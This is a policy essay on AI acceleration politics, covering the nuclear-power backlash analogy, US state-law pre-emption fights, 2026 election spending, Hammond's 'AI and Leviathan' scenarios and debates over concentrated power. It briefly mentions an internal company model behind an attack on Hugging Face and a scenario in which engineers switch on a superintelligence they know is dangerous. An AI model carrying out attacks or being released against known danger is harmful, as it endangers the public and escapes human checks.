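Moving fast can also cause an accident that turns the public against a technology for decades. Nuclear power is the usual example. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986.

In the United States, the slump began before the accident. Utilities had already stopped ordering reactors and had been cancelling earlier orders for several years. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates were high, and reactors cost far more to build than expected. Tighter regulation, which critics had won without a famous disaster to point to, also added to the cost.

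After 1979, no one can neatly divide the blame for the nuclear slump between accidents and costs, because accidents raised the costs. Regulators ordered changes to half-built reactors, and utilities' interest accumulated during the delays. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent would owe another $420 million in interest after a two-year delay. Three Mile Island probably made the slump deeper and longer, but the industry might have recovered if reactors had been cheap.

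Chernobyl had a clearer effect in some countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy permanently closed its last reactor in 1990. Neighbouring France, which depended more on nuclear power and had little coal or gas of its own, kept building reactors.

Even in the United States, most existing reactors stayed open. The number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990 because utilities finished many of those already under construction, but they started hardly any new ones. An industry can thus be too established to shut down and still stop growing, and an AI company relying on evasion should worry about that outcome.

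*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, an April Fools' joke posted on the forum LessWrong, draws strategic advice from the nuclear story. It argues that accelerationists should accept safety measures now, since a disaster could bring a slowdown lasting decades. It also argues that people who want a pause should oppose small safety measures, since these might prevent the minor disasters that would alarm the public. The post ends by rejecting this advice, warning that "AI safety is not a game" and that clever plans for complex systems can have irreversible consequences.

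One commenter seriously agreed with the half of the post addressed to accelerationists. That half doesn't require anyone to hope for a disaster, and it resembles the argument for pacing that Rao and Leicht make in earnest. But the post attributes nuclear power's stagnation to accidents alone, so it exaggerates how reliably a disaster stops a technology.

### The fight over state laws

Since 2025, the American AI industry and its allies have tried to evade regulation in a different way, by blocking state rules before they take effect. They have mainly sought national pre-emption of state laws. The dates below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), its companion article *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

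| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 sets up a task force to sue states and withholds some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute by the end of November |
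| June 2026 | Draft House bill by a Republican and a Democrat, with three years of pre-emption | The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's | The commission asked for comments |
| November 2026 | The bill's Democratic sponsor outlines a version that would keep stricter state laws | Full text not yet released |

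*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) also describes how Republicans tried to revive the idea in Congress in November 2025, a few weeks before the executive order.

Over sixteen months, the industry's prospects in Congress shrank from a ten-year ban on state AI rules to national minimum standards that states could exceed. Meanwhile, states kept legislating. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked him to veto it. On 22 November, the nation's governors jointly asked Congress to let states keep their authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

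The industry has had its greatest success in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI law was one of the most ambitious in the country, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Legal pressure on one state was evidently more effective than asking the Senate to stop all fifty states from regulating AI.

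The two sides disagree about what speed implies for pre-emption. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that a three-year ban would keep states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If capability doubles every four months, it would grow 512-fold in those three years, so pre-emption without strong national rules would greatly lengthen the response lag.

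### Money and the November 2026 elections

The industry's political spending followed a plan that had worked for cryptocurrency. Fairshake, a crypto-funded super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), attacked a few opponents so visibly that others in Congress became afraid to oppose it. Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a similar network for AI called Leading the Future, which favours light national regulation.

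Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending against him at $8 million. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and receives money from Anthropic, spent $15 million to support him. Leading the Future's spending worked if it was meant to defeat Bores, but had poor results if it was meant to scare other politicians into silence. Bores said the spending helped to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested.

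The totals for the whole election are easy to misread:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Share who won | 85 percent | 59 percent |

Leading the Future has the better record because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny, summarising an analysis by The Intercept, says that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The network lost most of its riskier races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network and a closely linked committee spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the source, on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

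Candidates who benefit from the network's money do not always support its position. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. But the network needs few allies to block a federal law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56 seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and the president can veto any bill they pass.

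The election was also a poor test of opinion about AI, because Democrats won almost everywhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates who made technology companies an issue and won, but it also describes a strong national swing against Republicans, so Graham might have lost even if AI had never come up.

### What voters said, and about what

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, though AI had barely been an election issue two years earlier.

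The wording of the two questions makes the answers hard to interpret. The second question combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills, a parent worried about chatbots and a builder hoping for construction work could all have given the same answer. Neither question asked whether the government should slow AI down or what rules it should make. People can also think AI is bad for society and still use it every day. Uber's riders, by contrast, were defending a service they used and liked.

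Data centres are the most visible part of the AI industry, and much of the opposition to it has focused on them. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict them. In Texas and Ohio, Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used voters' unease about data centres in successful campaigns against Republican incumbents. In Virginia, which has an enormous number of them, only 35 percent of voters said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community.

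The local politics of data centres are almost the opposite of Uber's. The people who got cheaper rides from Uber lived and voted in the cities it entered. A data centre serves customers all over the world, while its neighbours get the noise and the demand on the power grid. The faster companies build, the more people live near a data centre. A company that one town turns away can try the next, as Uber did, so 43 cities may not slow construction much, but it cannot move a finished building if the county changes its mind.

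### Does delay lead to worse rules?

Leicht argued in the spring of 2026 that accelerationists were damaging their own cause by stalling. He called the tactic "on borrowed time" and expected it to collapse around the 2028 presidential election. He reasoned that people who insist no rules are needed cannot also propose good ones, so their opponents would write the drafts that politicians turn to in a crisis. Meanwhile, careless companies would keep causing harm that the whole industry gets blamed for. Moderate politicians, with no record of acting on AI, would have no answer to populists who want to stop it.

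He therefore wants accelerationists to support a fairly broad law in 2027 that includes help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies. He thinks they should aim for a law that moderates can defend in 2028, even if a narrower one would be less trouble for the industry.

James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer, takes up this argument in *Regulate AI now*. He concedes that the polls look bad and the political pressure is real, but thinks there is also a case for staying calm. He points out that the call to "do something" assumes the politics are getting rougher and are unlikely to improve. If people get used to AI, as they got used to ride-hailing, then waiting is sensible, and accelerationists who make concessions now are making them at the worst moment.

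So far the politics have moved as Leicht predicted, and faster than he expected. The pre-emption offers in Congress got steadily worse for the industry, and the backlash came in time for the 2026 elections. Accepting three years of pre-emption with modest national rules in early 2026 would probably have left a company better off than having to bargain with a Democratic Congress now.

But accelerationists have several reasons not to worry much about a backlash. Colorado's rules became weaker as they were delayed, and the timetable of the EU's AI Act also loosened. The Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto may prevent a strict national law until 2029. Stalling also gained the industry time. Seventeen months passed without a comprehensive national law between the Senate vote in July 2025 and the end of November 2026. At a doubling every four months, capability would grow about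 19-fold in that time. Someone who cares mainly about reaching powerful AI soon might accept harsher rules later in exchange for that growth.

Blocking legislation does not stop officials from using powers they already have, however. In June, a friendly administration imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline, without any vote in Congress. A detailed law might have limited what officials could do and given Anthropic a procedure for challenging them. This is a better argument for Leicht's position than the elections are, since it does not depend on who wins in 2028.

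### No slower AI to compare with

Everyone arguing about this has only one history to draw on, in which AI advanced quickly. Opposition grew at the same time, but so did electricity demand, worries about jobs, hacking incidents and the unpopularity of a president who had allied himself with technology companies. If AI had advanced half as fast, voters might have been calmer, but they might also have had more time to organise against it.

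Thelen's comparison does not fill this gap, because Uber entered all three countries without waiting for permission. German courts stopped it within a year, so her study is good evidence that institutions affect the outcome, but it cannot show how Uber would have done if it had moved slowly. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because writers remember companies that survived, like Uber, or failed spectacularly, like Napster. Start-ups that closed soon after a regulator's first warning left little to study.

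On a smaller scale, researchers could compare towns where companies proposed large data centres with similar towns where they did not, and see which elected stricter officials. They could also compare states where employers adopted AI early with states where they adopted it late. These studies would measure how people respond to AI they can see around them, but would reveal little about how people respond to the speed of frontier AI development, because the newest models reach every state at almost the same time.

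## Who holds power when public institutions fall behind

When a legislature or regulator falls behind AI, somebody still decides how people may use the technology. It might be a president, the companies that own the best models, or millions of people running their own models. The fourth premise of the strategic argument is that the outcome will be better or safer than what public institutions would have produced. Whether this is true depends largely on who takes over those institutions' decisions.

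Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher in Washington, answered this question in detail in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. He broadly supports Andreessen's vision of the future and does not want to pause AI, but he thinks weakening the state is a poor way to make people free.

### How AI could weaken the state

Hammond imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Once some people own them, everyone else has a reason to buy a pair, even if they would all prefer a world without the glasses. People could respond by changing their customs, lining their walls with lead, or creating an authority that inspects everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks people have much the same choices with AI, because it also extracts information that used to stay hidden.

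Hammond's general argument is about transaction costs, which are the costs of finding information, striking bargains and checking that people keep them. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist. Companies do work themselves when outside contractors are hard to monitor. Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. If 10,000 households had to negotiate with 50 factories over smoke, they would need 500,000 separate deals, so it is cheaper for a government to tax the smoke. If AI agents could strike all those deals in an afternoon, people would need the government less.

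Lower costs can also enlarge a government. Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, which grew as railways and the telegraph let politicians monitor distant officials. He still expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because private organisations adopt AI faster and constitutions restrain governments more than they restrain companies. If AI made a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would let a suspect refuse the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a video of a job applicant.

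Private systems would then take over the work of public institutions. Hammond's main example is ride-hailing, which by his figures cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. Customer ratings did work that a licensing commission used to do. He imagines AI-written lawsuits overwhelming the courts in the 2030s and people turning to private AI judges that can decide a case in an afternoon. In his scenario, tax revenue falls as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated. By the 2040s, many cities are company towns, and anyone who wants to deploy a new AI system needs permission from a private infrastructure provider.

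The taxi example is weaker than it looks. Ride-hailing platforms replaced most of New York's taxis, but the government still regulated them and later limited the number of ride-hailing cars. Private judges also usually need public courts to enforce their rulings, since the loser can otherwise refuse to pay. Hammond's argument that better private services lead to a failing state depends on the assumption that the government barely changes for twenty years. He acknowledges this, and calls it the default scenario, not a prediction of what must happen.

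Hammond sees two bad outcomes. The state could collapse, or it could use AI to watch everyone. He warns that if developers release powerful models before defences can adapt, a few attacks might produce the surveillance state that advocates of open models fear most. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States introduced security measures that applied to everybody, and most of them stayed in place after the fear faded.

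He also argues that the small network states some people hope will replace today's governments would end up looking much like the countries they replaced. Stronger neighbours could conquer a small state, so network states would merge, harmonise their laws and sign treaties for protection.

His story ends around 2045, with engineers in a private city about to switch on a superintelligence they know is dangerous. "Besides, who's going to stop them?" he writes. This ending should worry people who want fast AI because they think it is safer, since the early years of AI could destroy the institutions that people need in the most dangerous years.

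### How long the printing press took

Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In England, cheap print helped religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, and he regards it as an underlying cause of the Civil War, which began in 1642. He dates the invention of the press to about two centuries before the war, but his AI scenario runs from 2024 to 2045, so a similar upheaval would take roughly a tenth of the time.

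That may be reasonable. AI spreads over an internet that already exists, whereas printing needed presses, paper and people who could read. Print also caused trouble in less than two centuries in some places. Martin Luther began his challenge to the Catholic Church in 1517, about seventy years after Gutenberg's invention. But the comparison provides no evidence that AI will take effect faster. Hammond bases that claim on extrapolating recent trends in computing.

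English institutions also responded faster than Hammond suggests. The old censorship collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that enforced it. Hammond dates the near-collapse of legal controls on the press to 1643, but that is the year Parliament introduced its own licensing system. Printers often ignored the new rules, but Parliament had introduced them only two years after the old system collapsed, during a civil war.

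The later effects of printing matter more for the fourth premise. Hammond thinks that printing led to wars and uprisings, and eventually to the modern nation-state, with its professional tax collectors and standing armies. Individual rights took a long time to come, and Hammond argues that they depended on strong central governments with working courts. Print did not have the same effect everywhere. China had printed books for centuries before Europe did, and its centralised state survived.

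### Too much state or too little

Hammond later developed the argument with two co-authors in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and protect rights, and a society strong enough to restrain the state. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to do its job is an "absent Leviathan". The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and because a new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them.

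*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to score the power of state and society through each country's history. Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor, and China leaves it after 1949 as the state becomes dominant. The Democratic Republic of the Congo finishes at about 3.2 for both state and society, while Colombia scores 5.7 for its state and 6.4 for its society. These scores are less informative than they look, because the model was probably trained on Acemoglu and Robinson's work and may be repeating their judgments. The account of the Congo also places Mobutu's rule before independence in 1960, although he seized power in 1965.

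AI could push a country towards despotism by letting the state enforce its laws completely. Drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign when a junction is empty, and police mostly ignore it. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, regulators could see it, and the company had to recall the software in 2022. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a state using AI to monitor every camera could treat people as strictly as it treated Tesla. They also doubt that AI agents would share the motives and loyalties of human officials. Human officials can refuse illegal orders, and a ruler who no longer needs them has less reason to fear that they will.

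AI could also weaken a country's government. It might help people hide money in arrangements too complicated for any tax inspector to follow, or help private organisations outperform the government until citizens see little reason to obey it.

Bullock and colleagues cite researchers who argue that factory employment helped democracy spread by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. By the same reasoning, faster automation could weaken the public as well as regulators, which is a problem for e/acc.

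The corridor model has two sides, state and society, and an AI company does not fit well on either. It is outside the government, so it counts as part of society. But a company that runs a town's cameras, courts and schools does not help residents restrain those who govern them. Officials in Washington might see one of Hammond's company towns as a place where the state is absent, while its residents might experience the company as a despotic state. Hammond points out that private organisations don't have to respect people's rights in the way governments do, and that people who dislike the terms can leave. Being able to leave protects them only if other places offer different terms, and they might not if the same two or three AI companies supply all of them.

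Bullock and colleagues would rather have governments use AI themselves than fall behind, but they describe a trial that shows why this is hard. A government's AI system flagged firms as fraudulent, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted slowly and inconsistently because nobody had set up a process for following up.

### Presidents act faster than parliaments

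Power can also shift within a government. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argued that liberal democracies are designed for the executive to act quickly and for legislatures and courts to deliberate. This worked well when society moved more slowly. When society speeds up, he argued, the slowness that made legislatures and courts valuable becomes a liability, and the executive gains power at their expense.

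*Globalization and Exceptional Powers* describes the result in the twentieth century, when legislatures declined in almost all the advanced liberal countries while executives and administrative agencies received vague but substantial powers to make law. In *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*, Scheuerman argues that reforming a constitution properly takes wide public participation and a lot of time, so rapid change favours less democratic ways of adapting it. An amendment to cover a new technology may take years, but a president can stretch an old clause to cover it in a week.

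American AI policy in 2026 fits this description. Congress passed no comprehensive law, but the executive branch restricted Claude Fable 5 within three days of its release, and the White House negotiated its own accord with the leading companies. If Scheuerman is right, someone who accelerates AI to escape Congress may hand Congress's power to the president. That would be a bad outcome for anyone who fears concentrated power, because a president can decide alone and in secret, while a legislature has hundreds of members who argue in public.

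IPS Journal's *Welcome to high speed democracy* argues that acceleration leads to "government by fiat" by a few ruling-party politicians. But it also says that a sluggish response to a pandemic would amount to a crime, so even critics of fast government sometimes want it.

Social acceleration theory is hard to test. *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a research plan by the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, repeats the criticism that the theory "lacks causal and empirical precision". Wars, economic crises and the welfare state also gave executives more power in the twentieth century, and nobody has separated their effects from that of speed. The US Senate's 60-vote rule would make Congress slow even if technology did not change. In the EU, a legislature did make the rules for AI models, though it was slow.

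### A short lead with lasting effects

Rapid change might also help people who are already powerful. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of de facto power (the ability to get their way in practice, whatever the law says), which they could use to capture institutions.

A temporary advantage in AI can be enough to gain lasting power. Suppose that for one year, a president's party has AI that predicts and influences voters far better than its opponents can. The party wins the election, and the president appoints judges who serve for life. Those judges remain in office after the opponents get the same AI a year later.

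Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in skill between AI companies could turn into large differences in power. If AI capability doubles every four months, a company that is two months ahead has models about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If the doubling time falls to half a month, the same two-month lead makes its models 16 times as capable, and the rival may no longer be able to compete.

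Cunningham and colleagues list these possibilities without modelling them. They do model whether AI research has started to speed itself up without extra people or chips, and they think it probably has not. For that to happen, they calculate, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic said that Claude had made them four times as productive after its score had risen by 16 points, which works out at about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably exaggerated, but also that the gain per point has been increasing. So the largest gaps between companies are a danger for the near future more than a reality in 2026.

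Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a "tail risk", an unlikely but terrible outcome, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He also thinks AI might create abundance and unprecedented freedom. Speed alone does not determine which outcome occurs.

### Is power over AI spreading out?

Verdon hopes that many people and companies will hold power over AI, so that no small group can control it. The best evidence in his favor is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, stay close behind closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch estimated that they trailed by about three months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, whose models trail American ones by seven months. By either figure, AI close to the best in the world becomes available to everyone within a year.

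The capability gap between a model and the leader depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 1.7 times as capable as a model three months behind and 3.4 times as capable as one seven months behind. If the doubling time falls to two months, those ratios rise to 2.8 and 11. Faster progress therefore widens the gap even when the lag stays constant, which puts effective accelerationism's goals of speed and dispersed power in tension.

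The lag also covers only models that companies have released. Companies have internal models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so they may be further ahead than the public knows. A person who can download a large model may not own the chips to run it, let alone thousands of copies.

Open-weight developers also depend on the leaders. Some rely on distilling the leaders' models, which the leaders are trying to prevent. Open-weight developers can also stop publishing their models at any time, and a company might do so once it had a model valuable enough to keep private.

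The small number of companies at the frontier is evidence against Verdon. The most important responses to Amodei's pacing proposal came from Altman, Musk and Hassabis. An industry has not dispersed much power if four men can seriously discuss the pace of its technology for the whole world. But their companies also compete. Three companies that undercut each other's prices have less power over customers than one company would, even if they have just as much power over politicians when they agree.

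Companies also keep some abilities for chosen users. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5 only to selected cybersecurity partners. It had a good reason, since defenders need time to repair flaws before criminals find them, but a private company still decides who gets the stronger tools. How much power this gives Anthropic depends on how long the advantage lasts. If open-weight models catch up in a few months, the restriction is a head start for defenders, but if those models fall further behind, it becomes closer to a private licensing system.

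A list of partners doesn't show which hospitals or small companies asked for access and did not get it. It also leaves out what people can do with ordinary models, which can find some of the same flaws, as Anthropic argued in the case of Fable 5.

This evidence supports Verdon's hope more strongly for last year's models than for this year's. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, but only a few organizations still control the newest models and the computers that run them.

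### Does regulation concentrate power more than speed does?

An accelerationist can reply that regulation would make this worse. It burdens small companies most, and it gives officials a kind of power that no company has. They can block a model, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

Hammond's scenario gives this reply some support. He imagines the gap between open and closed models growing by about 2030, partly because the risk of lawsuits and penalties drives the most ambitious open-source projects underground. But the gap also grows because each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last, which would favour rich companies even if there were no rules.

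Hyperdimensional's *AGI and Political Unrest* makes the related argument that regulating AI at an early stage could worsen the federal government's existing problems of legitimacy and competence. It recommends that governments first provide basics such as public safety, sound budgets and reliable energy. This is a reason to doubt that regulators would do well, but it does not show that they would concentrate power more than the market does.

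The history so far counts against the accelerationist reply that regulation causes concentration in the AI industry. Only a few companies lead it in the United States, even without a comprehensive national AI law, so regulation cannot be the main cause. Accelerationists can answer that strict rules would have left even fewer companies, which nobody can test.

Future laws, especially those that exempt small developers, could help show whether regulation or the cost of keeping up with fast progress does more to keep small companies from challenging large ones. Suppose a law applies only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on computing power. If the law's burden is the bigger obstacle, many small companies should keep their spending just below $100 million or sell themselves to a larger rival. If they cross the threshold freely and still fall behind because they cannot buy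 enough chips, the cost of keeping up is the bigger obstacle.

Researchers could also count the developers whose best model is at least half as capable as the leader's. If that number falls while AI speeds up and the rules stay the same, speed is concentrating power. If it holds steady as AI speeds up but drops soon after a licensing law takes effect, the accelerationists are right that regulation concentrates power. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, a single merger or bankruptcy could make a count over only a year or two misleading.

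Both tests concern power among companies. Comparing that with the power of officials would also require records of how often governments block models, what reasons they give, and how often courts make them reverse the decision.
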